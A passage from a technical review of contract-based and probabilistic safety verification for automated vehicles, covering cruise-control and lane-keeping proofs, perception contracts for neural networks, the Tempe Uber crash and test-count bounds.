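| Lane: geometric | 12 | Failed | 4.9 min |
| Lane: model-predictive | 1,521 | Passed | 7.8 min |

Both controllers that passed are model-predictive, so at each step they choose the command that gives the best predicted motion over the next few steps. Nenchev and colleagues attribute this success largely to the information the controllers use. Both contain the same vehicle model and limits as the check, and the cruise version also uses the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which the others ignore. The geometric lane keeper also passed once the researchers doubled the parameter that sets how strongly it steers back to the centre.

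In the three cruise-control failures, the vehicle ahead brakes while the gap is short. The proportional controller barely responds. The non-linear and neural controllers brake at almost the full 4 m/s², but the car still leaves the safe set. In the lane-keeping counterexamples, the car is moving fast and pointing well away from the direction of the road.

A failure is less serious than it sounds, because it shows only that at least one state in the set leads out of it. All the cruise controllers aim for a gap of 1.8 s, and they may meet a gap of 0.8 s only when another car cuts in. A controller can also be safe on a smaller invariant set and fail on the largest one, where some states leave it hardly any choice of command. Still, cars do cut in, so a developer would want to know about the failure.

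Learned cruise control may still be able to pass, despite the failed network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a check of larger networks, with two or four layers of 64 units. The tool found regions of unsafe states, but after the larger network was retrained, the tool certified it everywhere except in one region, which an emergency-braking backup could cover.

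### Does the argument go round in a circle?

Each controller assumes something about the other, which can make a proof circular. Nenchev and colleagues argue that their proof is not circular, because the two checks depend on independent conditions and their limits on speed and curvature overlap only partly.

The conclusion is right for the fixed ranges, but a better reason is that neither controller needs to assume anything about the other to stay within its range. The lane keeper's output has a hard limit of 0.15 per metre at any speed. In the model, the cruise controller can keep the speed between 1 and 130 km/h whatever the lane keeper does. Both assumptions are therefore discharged outright, just as a fixed braking limit broke the loop between planning and prediction.

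An earlier proof for the same pair of functions explicitly uses circular assumptions. In *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) let lane keeping assume a speed range, while cruise control assumes a bound on the product of sideways speed and turning rate. CoCoSaFe's model neglects this coupling. All the bounds are constant, and neither controller can break its guarantee before the other has broken its own. The proof models the road as a turning rate that may vary freely up to a maximum, so it allows a bend to tighten without warning within that limit.

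The condition v ≤ √(gμ/κ) is harder, because its two sides change at very different rates. The lane keeper can command a new curvature at every step, but the cruise controller can reduce the speed by at most 0.8 m/s per step.

A car is travelling at 33.8 m/s in a bend of curvature 0.006, the highest speed that μ = 0.7 allows there. The bend tightens to 0.06, where the limit is 10.7 m/s, and the car has no preview of the road. One step later it is still travelling at 33 m/s. At full braking it needs 5.8 seconds and 129 m to slow to the new limit. Until then, either the tyres slide or the lane keeper steers less and the car leaves its lane.

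The one-step check doesn't appear to catch this, because it uses the same curvature for the current state and the next one. It shows only that the controller keeps the car safe while the curvature stays constant. A state that is safe in a sharp bend is also safe in a gentle one, so the order of the sets helps when the road straightens but not when the bend tightens. In a tightening bend, the car can be inside the safe set for the old curvature but outside the safe set for the new one. Lane keeping has a corresponding problem when the car speeds up, because it moves into a segment with a smaller safe set.

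The published proof avoids the gap by using only the states common to all the sets. This covers a tightening bend, but the states common to all the cruise-control sets are those that are safe in the sharpest bend, so at μ = 0.7 the car could never exceed 6.8 m/s. Nenchev and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is generally conservative without a preview of the curvature. They suggest adding previewed values to the model's state, although their case study doesn't do this for curvature.

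The amount of preview needed depends on the road. A car at the limit that brakes at 4 m/s² can follow a bend whose radius shrinks by up to about 1.2 m per metre travelled. Even this is optimistic, because at the limit turning uses all the tyre grip and leaves none for braking. To keep 4 m/s² of braking available at μ = 0.7, the speed limits in the table would have to be about 10% lower. How hard the cruise controller can brake therefore depends on how sharply the lane keeper is steering, and the model leaves out this dependence.

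So the contract isn't circular for constant bounds, but it needs another clause to cover changing ones. That clause must limit how fast the curvature may rise or specify how far in advance the cruise controller receives the new value.

### What the proof assumes

The largest assumption is perfect perception. Both controllers always receive complete and accurate information, so the proof doesn't cover the difficult part of perception. Nenchev and colleagues note that a model can include some aspects of imperfect sensing. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025) adds a bounded extra term to the cruise-control model, which the checker may set to any value within the bound. Someone still has to show that the real errors stay within such a bound, which is a task for perception contracts.

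The proof also relies heavily on the other driver braking at no more than 2 m/s². Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s with the minimum gap of 24 m, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². It stops after 75 m, but the car behind, braking immediately at its full 4 m/s², needs 112.5 m and has only 99 m. The proof doesn't rule out this collision because it assumes the vehicle in front never brakes that hard.

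The model also makes several assumptions that are easier to overlook. It uses one fixed value for friction, though halving the friction lowers every safe cornering speed by 29%. Acceleration and braking commands take effect immediately in the model. It is exact only at steps 0.2 s apart, but between steps the car can exceed its limits by at most a few centimetres.

Under these assumptions, a manufacturer that updates only the cruise controller and keeps its contract the same can reuse the lane keeper's verification result and the safe sets. Nenchev and colleagues also propose using the safe sets during driving to detect when a controller that failed the check is about to take the car outside them.

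### Dividing by manoeuvre or by road

*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) instead divides the driving task into three operations, which are following a road, merging and crossing. Each operation has its own rule for choosing the speed. When merging or crossing, the car approaches at a speed that still lets it stop, and it proceeds only once a clearance condition holds.

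At a yield sign, for example, the car assumes an approaching vehicle is moving at the speed limit. That vehicle must be far enough away to continue at that speed while the car clears the junction, and then still have room to brake to a stop. If the limit is 50 km/h, the car needs four seconds to clear the junction and the other vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s², the required distance is 84 m. If no vehicle is in sight, the car assumes there is one just beyond the edge of its view.

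Bozga and Sifakis prove that if all vehicles start in a safe state and follow these rules, they never collide. Each vehicle stays within its own free space, a stretch of its route that doesn't overlap with any other vehicle's. The proof requires that junctions be far enough apart that a car never has to deal with two at once, and that the visible part of the route never shrink. It also assumes that perception is solved and that every other driver obeys the rules, which is unlikely on a city street.

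Bozga and Sifakis's rule for speed limits supplies the condition missing from the example of the tightening bend. If B(v) is the distance needed to stop from speed v, a car may approach a lower limit V at distance D only if B(v) ≤ D + B(V). The bend of curvature 0.06 can be treated as a limit of 10.7 m/s. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 143 m from 33.8 m/s and 14 m from 10.7 m/s, so the car needs 129 m of warning, the same distance as before. But these rules control only speed. They assume that the shape of the road determines the steering angle, so they leave out the lane keeper whose behaviour CoCoSaFe checks.

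*Compositional and Contract-based Verification for Autonomous Driving on Road Networks* (DeCastro, Alonso-Mora and colleagues at MIT, 2017) divides the task by place. The method builds a library of verified models of local pieces of road and joins them with contracts that it generates during verification. The project's MIT page gives intersections and road segments as examples of these pieces. A new road shape needs its own model, but the rest of the library stays valid. The researchers used the method to certify controllers on parts of Manhattan's road network.

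*Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving* (Liebenwein, 2018) derives the contracts from reachable sets, the states a car can get into from a given start. The method alternates between searching for traffic situations that violate a contract and recomputing the contract to exclude them. The guarantee depends on probabilistic models of how other traffic behaves, whereas Bozga and Sifakis rely on every driver keeping to the rules. A contract at the boundary between two pieces of road could set the maximum speed for entering a sharp bend. One would then have to show, using the model of the piece before the bend, that the car can slow down in time.

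## Contracts for a neural network that perceives

The proof for cruise control and lane keeping assumed perfect perception. In a real car, a neural network may estimate the gap and the position in the lane from camera images, so someone has to specify what the network must deliver. The obvious requirement, "detect every pedestrian", is very hard to state in a form that a program can check.

### Why engineers avoid conditions on pixels

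A formal requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula that picks out those images. A pedestrian may be 40 pixels tall, sit in a wheelchair or stand half hidden behind a van. In practice, a person has to look at the image and decide. Even a perfect formula could not always establish that a pedestrian is in the street, because a life-size photograph of one on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a real one. In their 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues noted that researchers had no clear consensus on how to formally define correctness for a learned component.

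That paper tried to avoid the problem by using small regions of inputs. A program groups training examples that lie close together and share a label. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input within some distance of the group's centre. The paper applied this method to a network that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The tool proved 177 regions safe, although for 52 of these it ruled out only particular wrong advice. But that network takes five numbers as input, whereas the camera image in the same paper has 1.8 million. The contract also gives no guarantee outside the proven regions, so the vehicle needs a guard that recognises such inputs and switches to a fail-safe action.

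Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, reason about pixels, but only within one computer-generated scene. For a region of possible camera positions, their program computes the range of colours each pixel can take. It then passes these ranges through the network to find every direction the network might output. This can prove that no path from the starting region hits an object in that scene. However, the scene's objects and surface colours are fixed, so a different time of day or one more parked car counts as a different scene.

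The contracts in the other methods in this section relate the network's estimate directly to the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, without referring to pixels, as in "when the true gap is 43 m, the estimate is at most 45 m". These methods treat the camera, the weather and the network as one component that takes the true state as input and outputs an estimate.

### Working backwards from the controller

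In their 2023 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed only M₁, the controller and the vehicle's motion, to find which sequences of estimates keep it safe. These sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on M₁'s surroundings that keeps the system safe. A network satisfies this assumption exactly when the complete system is safe. Any stricter condition would reject some networks that would keep the system safe.

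They first check M₁ with perfect perception, to find faults that have nothing to do with the network. The algorithm then treats M₁ as a machine with a finite number of states, which changes state at each event, such as a command, a new true position or a new estimate. It has five steps:

1. Join M₁ to an error automaton, a small machine that enters an error state as soon as the vehicle violates the safety property. Hide all events except those at the interface, which are the true values and the estimates.
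2. Propagate errors backwards. If a hidden event or a change in the true position leads from a state to the error state, mark that state as an error too. Perception can affect the vehicle only through its estimates, so at that point it can no longer prevent the violation.
3. Make the machine deterministic. Because some events are hidden, one visible sequence may lead to several states. The algorithm merges them, and if any of them is an error, the merged state counts as an error.
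4. Complete the machine. M₁ never produces some sequences, so the assumption has no reason to forbid them. The algorithm sends them to an extra state that permits everything.
5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the ones the assumption permits.

The test case was an aeroplane that follows the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates from a picture how far the plane is from the line and at what angle it points. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction. In the coarsest model, the position is left, centre (within 2.7 m of the line) or right, and the heading is left, straight or right. That gives nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each by turning left, turning right or going straight.

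The plane starts in the centre, heading straight, where every estimate is harmless. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the plane moves to the right of the line and points further right. The next estimate must then make the controller turn left. Three of the nine estimates do so: "centre, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "right, heading right". The network can therefore place a plane in the centre when it is 7 m off, provided it gets the heading correct. A contract that limited every error to 2 m would reject this harmless estimate.

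Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn the assumption into separate statements of this kind, which list the safe estimates for each true state. If the network satisfies all of them, it satisfies the assumption. Engineers can test each statement on single images with known positions rather than on whole sequences. The project's industrial partner uses the statements to help work out requirements for the network.

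With finer divisions of the distance, the assumption stays much smaller than M₁:

| Distance values | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

This is because every command in the published model has exactly one result, so anyone who knows where the plane started and which commands it received can work out where it is. The seven states of the smallest assumption match the seven combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach without an error. The assumption is in effect a record of where the plane must be. It is compact but relies heavily on the motion model, so the record is wrong if a gust of wind pushes the real plane sideways.

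### Using the assumption as a runtime monitor

No one can prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose to check it during operation. A runtime monitor checks each new estimate against the assumption and aborts the run if the estimate violates it. But the monitor doesn't have the plane's true position, which the network is there to estimate, so they compute a second assumption that involves only estimates.

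The second assumption is never more permissive than the first, and it is often stricter. Suppose the estimates so far are compatible with two true positions, centre and right. An estimate that triggers a right turn is harmless in the centre, but on the right it sends the plane off the taxiway. A monitor with access to the true position would block the estimate only when the plane is on the right, but a monitor without that access has to block it in both cases. Merging states in step 3 has this effect, and in the worst case it leaves no permitted sequence. In the taxiing model, the second assumption is no stricter than the first, because the monitor can calculate the true position from the commands. It could not do so if the model included wind.

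To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it confused one position or heading with another. They found that the probability of an intervention approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network than for a less accurate one. This is unsurprising given the published confusion rates. The network places the plane in the centre 40% of the time when it is right of centre, and gets the heading correct only 52% of the time when the plane is heading right. At these rates, the network produces a forbidden estimate about 26% of the time when the plane is both right of centre and heading right.

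So the monitor prevents the violation, but it aborts repeatedly to do so. A plane on a taxiway can usually stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do so safely, so a car with such a monitor also needs a safe way to continue.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois starts from measurements of the actual network. A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x the set M(x) of estimates that perception may output there. If o(x, e) is the estimate that perception produces in state x and environment e (the light or the fog, for instance), Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two conditions:

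- **Conformance:** for every state and environment in the stated ranges, o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if perception may output any value in M(x) whenever the true state is x, the controlled vehicle still meets its safety requirement.

Conformance concerns only perception. Correctness concerns only the controller and the vehicle, and engineers can check it without the network.

The car that brakes for a stationary obstacle from 20 m/s shows how much freedom a contract can leave. It commands full braking at an estimated gap of 45.3 m and needs a true gap of 43.3 m to stop. The earlier contract limited the error to 2 m at every distance, which is more than safety requires. At a true gap of 100 m, the network could output anything. Even an estimate of 300 m would be safe there, because the car still has room to brake later. The estimate has to be right only by the time the true gap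 falls to 43.3 m, when it must be at most 45.3 m. (This assumes that the car doesn't release the brakes once it has applied them.)

The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a network conforms easily to a contract with large sets, but large sets include estimates that make the vehicle unsafe. Li and colleagues look for a compromise with an algorithm called DaRePC. It samples states and environments, runs the perception software on each, and fits a centre and a radius for M(x) so that the set contains a chosen share of the estimates, such as 90%. It then computes every state the vehicle could reach if perception output any value in M(x). If all of these states meet the requirement, the contract is correct. If every state reachable at some moment violates the requirement, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some of the reachable states violate it, the algorithm divides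 the set of starting states, removes the environments in which the estimates are worst, fits a new contract and tries again.

They tested this in simulation, but with real perception software, on an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point. One network finds key points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation.

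| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in other environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Whether the algorithm accepted an environment for the aircraft depended on both the ambient light and the sun's angle. It removed one region with nearly normal ambient light because glare from the sun hid the key points. With the sun at the same angle and dimmer ambient light, it kept the environment because the sun made up for the missing light. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily miss this interaction. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it violated the requirement.

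These results are weaker than a proof, because the theorem that links the contract to safety requires every estimate to lie in M(x), and 92.4% falls short of that. In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per landing. All 30 aircraft met the requirement, but one left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable. The controller evidently recovers from isolated errors, though the proof does not guarantee this. The percentages also apply only if conditions in use resemble those in the sample, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

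The weakest assumption takes no account of the actual perception system, so a developer who is still choosing a network can use it as a specification. A perception contract is more informative for a developer who already has a network, because it identifies the light and fog conditions in which that network appears to be good enough.

### From the estimate back to the truth

During a drive, the car has an estimate y but not the true state x, so it can't look up M(x). It can use the map in reverse, as

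M⁻¹(y) = the set of all x such that y lies in M(x)

which contains every true state that could have produced the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a small neural network to produce such a set directly. Their quadcopter must find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm. For each estimate of the pad's position, the network outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position and also large ones, since an ellipsoid the size of the room would never miss. If the ellipsoid doesn't fit in the box, the quadcopter flies to another point and measures again. It landed safely in 10 of 10 runs. When it simply trusted its estimates, it failed in 9 of 10.

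Enlarging the buffer in which the camera software stores images also made the inverse contract unreliable. A larger buffer means that the quadcopter works with older images. Sun and colleagues trained the network with a buffer of one image, and at that setting the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of tests. The figure rose to 2.05% with three images and 11.05% with five. Each test had only about 300 measurements, too few to estimate a rate as low as 0.19% reliably, but the trend is clear.

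*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to cars. For each estimate, a learned model generates a set of possible true states. A risk function selects the most dangerous state, such as the one with the shortest gap to the car ahead, and the controller acts as if that state were real. If the generated set always contains the true state, and a command that is safe in one state is also safe in any less risky state, the car stays within its invariant set.

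Miao and colleagues tested this in 54 scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe, and corrected drives took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state had fallen outside the computed set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

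The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. All three used the same networks and the same learned model, so whether a perception system is good enough depends on the controller that receives its estimates.

The risk function also fits steering less well than braking. Braking for the shortest possible gap is still safe if the actual gap is longer. But a steering command that keeps a car at the left edge of its lane from leaving it would push a car at the right edge out. The risk ordering therefore works for steering only when the possible positions are close enough together that they all need the same correction.

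### Contracts as a way to find faults

Engineers can also use contracts to identify which module failed. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts by hand for a motorway drive in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*. Perception must place each vehicle ahead in the correct lane, with a tolerance of 2 m along the road. Control must brake whenever the estimated gap is no more than the braking distance plus 1 m. Other drivers must not cut in too close for the car to stop. A model checker confirmed within seconds that these contracts together rule out a collision with a vehicle ahead.

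They then ran InterFuser, an existing learned driving agent, through 288 drives in CARLA and compared its behaviour with the contracts. It crashed in 62 of them. In the dangerous moments just before the crash, perception broke its contract in 58 cases, control in 52, and both in 51. In the other three crashes, neither module broke its contract. Another car had hit the automated car from behind or from the side and dragged it along, and the crash detector had counted this as a frontal collision.

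Over whole drives, InterFuser's perception broke its contract in 169 of the 288, so in at least 107 drives it did so without a crash. A developer who counts only crashes would miss these violations. But a safety proof for InterFuser could not rely on this contract, because perception broke it in more than half of the drives.

No one designed InterFuser to meet these contracts, so a module can break one without being faulty. For example, when another car straddles two lanes, the agent may plan a path past it, but the contract requires it to brake. Goyal and colleagues argue that it should brake, and they treat such cases as faults. They also accept that a contract can be too strict and need to be weakened.

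Once the danger had begun, the car could still have stopped in time in only one of the 62 crashes. This may be partly because the agent, InterFuser, detects nothing beyond 20 m. At the braking rate the researchers assume, a car can stop within that distance only from below 49 km/h. The contracts apply only to vehicles within 20 m, so they don't reveal that this range is too short for a motorway.

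### The assumption behind the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 m away and travelling at about 20 m/s. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 28 m.

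The software forecast each object's path from its class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and from its earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
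| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

None of these forecasts had her walking across the road. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 23 m from her and could no longer stop in time. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at a phone. The forecasts were only one of several causes, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of operators.

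In contract terms, prediction assumed that perception would give an object the same class for long enough to build up a record of its movement. Perception had never guaranteed this, and it did not keep the class stable for a person with a bicycle at night. A contract that limited only the error in each position would not have revealed the problem, because every position could have been accurate.

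The correctness condition of a perception contract could have revealed that Uber's software discarded an object's history when its class changed. Under that condition, perception may output any permitted value at any moment. If a person with a bicycle may appear as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", the check includes every possible alternation between these classes. The check would have exposed the flaw only if the engineers had included the classes and the software's memory of earlier positions in their model. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Prediction therefore no longer assumes that an object's class stays the same, which perception could not guarantee.

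### A true value for every estimate

In all these methods, the interface carries quantities that have a true value in the world. The taxiing plane is some distance from the centre line, whatever the network outputs, and the car in Tempe had a person with a bicycle in front of it. Conformance depends on this because deciding whether an estimate belongs in M(x) requires knowing x and what the estimate measures. The weakest assumption depends on it too, because the controller's rules give each estimate a fixed meaning, such as "right of centre, so turn left".

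Developers also need the true value to test conformance. Li and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues took it from a simulator. Sun and colleagues used a motion-capture system in a 6 m by 6 m room. On public roads, developers need more accurate sensors or people to label recorded images, and they can test conformance only where they have those measurements or labels.

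## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

In the simulated aircraft landings, 92.4% of the sampled estimates lay inside the perception contract, but the safety theorem applies only if all of them do. Learned modules sometimes fail, so engineers may have to weaken the claim to a contract that specifies how often perception meets its guarantee, for example in at least 99% of drives. Chaining such contracts gives a probability that the whole vehicle is safe.

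### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose the contracts of two modules together imply safety, and that in a randomly chosen drive they hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂. The proof fails only if at least one contract fails. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so

P(both contracts hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

If five modules have contracts that each hold with probability 0.99, their failure probabilities add up to 0.05. The union bound therefore guarantees only that all five contracts hold together with probability at least 0.95.

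The rule needs no assumption about how the failures are related. If the five modules failed independently, the result would be 0.99⁵, or 0.951, so proving independence would barely improve the guarantee here. If they always failed in the same drives, the result would be 0.99.

If each of five modules keeps its contract with probability 0.99, all five contracts hold together with probability at least 0.95. Up to one drive in twenty then has no proof of safety, although a broken contract often does no harm. To guarantee at most one failure in a million drives, each module may fail only once in five million. All the probabilities must also refer to the same population of drives. If the brake supplier measured 0.99 on a dry test track and the perception team measured 0.99 on winter roads, adding their failure probabilities does not give a valid bound for either setting.

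### How many tests a probability needs

Suppose a module passes n tests without a failure, and the testers drew these at random from the drives it will face. If its true probability of passing were below p, the chance of such a clean run would be below pⁿ. The testers choose n so that this chance is at most 1 − c, where c is the confidence they want:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(p)

Showing 99.9% reliability at 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 tests. Showing that a module fails at most once in a million drives, at the same confidence, takes about 6.9 million. The confidence level affects the number of tests much less, since lowering it to 95% still leaves 3 million.

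A single failure raises the required number from 6.9 million to about 9.2 million. If the developers retrain the network to fix the failure, they have to start the count again because the network is now different. They also have to choose n in advance, because testing until the result looks good would overstate their confidence.

When a safety argument uses two test results, either may be wrong because of an unlucky sample. With 99.9% confidence in each, the confidence in both is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, if the two sets of evidence are independent. Without that assumption, the union bound gives at least 0.999 + 0.999 − 1, which is also 99.8%. Dependence matters more when the tests share a mistake. If two teams use the same simulator and it never produces glare, both results can be wrong. The confidence figure doesn't cover this risk because it accounts only for sampling error.

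### Proofs, assumptions and simulations in one argument

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines different kinds of evidence. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing a random population of scenes. Engineers support each contract with a formal proof, an assumption or simulated tests. The tool then uses the operators of the contract algebra to combine the contracts, adds up the chances of failure and lists the evidence for each claim.

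The main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the car ahead, at speeds of up to 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). Radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance, and the perception module outputs the median of the three. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the conventional parts.

| Part | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed from the manufacturer |
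| Laser sensor | Within 0.1 m if there is no rain or snow | Assumed from the manufacturer |
| Median filter | Outputs the middle value | Lean proof |
| Control | Full braking when the estimate falls to a threshold | Lean proof |
| Brakes | Full braking cuts the speed by 0.9 m/s per time step | Assumed to hold with probability 99% |
| Perception in all other scenes | Within 0.1 m | Simulation |

The median of three numbers lies between any two of them. So when the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. Perception therefore needs no testing in the 35% of scenes where the automated car is behind a wide car in dry weather.

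To use this, Vin and colleagues introduce an operator called weak merge. It joins two contracts into one that applies whenever either assumption holds and promises that at least one of the guarantees will hold. In this example both contracts promise the same accuracy, so the merged contract simply promises it everywhere. If the first contract covers a share q of the scenes, the merged contract holds with probability

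q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

where p₂ refers to the remaining scenes. The proof sets p₁ to 1. Because the weather and the other car's width are fixed at the start of a scene, the tool can count an exempt scene as passed without simulating it, and spend all its computing time on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound for the whole system was 94.59% with the exemption and 91.55% without it. The higher figure follows from the union bound, since 95.59% for perception plus 99% for the brakes, minus 100%, is 94.59%. It holds with 99.8% confidence. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the exemption gave a higher bound than eight hours without it.

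The printed record from Vin and colleagues shows that their alternative method also used contracts, although they describe it as testing the system as a monolith. They tested perception in every scene, then added the same proofs and the same assumptions about the brakes. They counted a drive as a failure if the distance estimate was ever off by more than 0.1 m, even if the car stopped safely. Testing the whole car and counting only violations of the 5 m gap might have given a better bound than either method.

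The test counts also cast doubt on whether perception always meets its contract in the exempt scenes. When the researchers tested perception in all scenes, it broke its contract in 220 of 3,594 runs, or 6.1%. When they tested only the harder 65% of scenes, it did so in 197 of 3,643 runs, or 5.4%. If perception never failed in the exempt scenes, the rate over all scenes should be about 3.5% (65% of 5.4%). The measured 6.1% also exceeds the 4.4% allowed by the perception bound of 95.59%. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors don't always meet the guarantees assumed for them. Testing that skips scenes because of an assumption can't show whether the assumption is false in those scenes.

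Each sensor in the example takes the true distance and adds an error. The radar sometimes reads too high behind a narrow car, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera adds a little random noise. The example therefore contains no neural network that interprets images, so it omits the mistakes such a network makes with an overturned lorry or a low sun.

In the tool's other example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and the baseline does test the whole system. None of the runs failed, so the formula for n applies directly. In eight hours, the baseline's 1,752 runs gave a bound of 99.61%. When proofs and assumed sensor guarantees covered 53% of the scenes, a similar number of runs counted as 3,718 and gave a bound of 99.81%.

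Exempting a share q of the scenes divides the number of simulations by a constant factor of 1/(1 − q), which is about 2 for the drone. Proofs would have to cover 99% of the scenes to cut the 6.9 million tests to 69,000. At the drone simulator's speed of about 16 seconds a run, one computer would take 3.6 years to run all 6.9 million.

Writing the proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. The researchers spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, and Lean rejects faulty proofs, including those written by AI. However, this process doesn't detect a contract that states the wrong requirement.

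### From error rates to the chance of leaving the taxiway

ScenicProver counts any broken contract as a failure, but a vehicle often recovers from a wrong estimate. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) accounts for such recoveries in its analysis of the taxiing network. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities showing how often the network gives each estimate for each true state. For example, of 7,035 images with the plane heading straight, the network classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right.

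Combining this table with the controller and the plane's motion gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps.

The calculation starts with the plane in the centre, heading straight. At the published error rates, the controller wrongly turns it right with a probability of 26.6%, mostly because the network misclassifies its heading as left. Once the plane is right of centre and pointing right, the controller turns it right again with a probability of 3.7%, which takes it past the permitted angle. The probability of both errors in a row is therefore about 1%.

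The size of the network doesn't matter, because the table's size depends only on the number of states and estimates. PRISM analyzes 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. But the table's entries are approximations from a finite set of images, so the researchers also wanted confidence intervals for the final result. Calculating those is much harder, and they could do it for only four steps within a two-hour limit.

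They also add a guard that examines values inside the network and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images. On these, the share of correct headings rises from 70% to 76%. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

### Collisions per kilometre

A regulator may want a rate per kilometre rather than a probability per drive. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, derive one for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road with occasional stationary obstacles. It brakes fully once an estimated distance falls below a threshold. A collision requires both an obstacle and a failure to detect it in time, so the two rates multiply:

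collisions per km = obstacles per km × probability of missing an obstacle

With fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and a miss probability below 0.001, the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

The multiplication reduces the testing needed. To show at 90% confidence that there is at most one collision per million km, a direct road test must cover about 2.3 million km without a collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 16,000 perception samples and 26,500 km of road surveyed for obstacles would probably be enough if the true rates are half the permitted ones. The survey also remains valid when the perception software changes.

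The saving depends on testing perception with the obstacles found on the road. A miss rate measured on cardboard boxes in a laboratory can't be multiplied by the frequency of black tyres on a motorway. The example also treats unnecessary braking as harmless, which it isn't when another car follows closely. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point this out and present the example as an illustration rather than a realistic system.

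### Errors that persist from frame to frame

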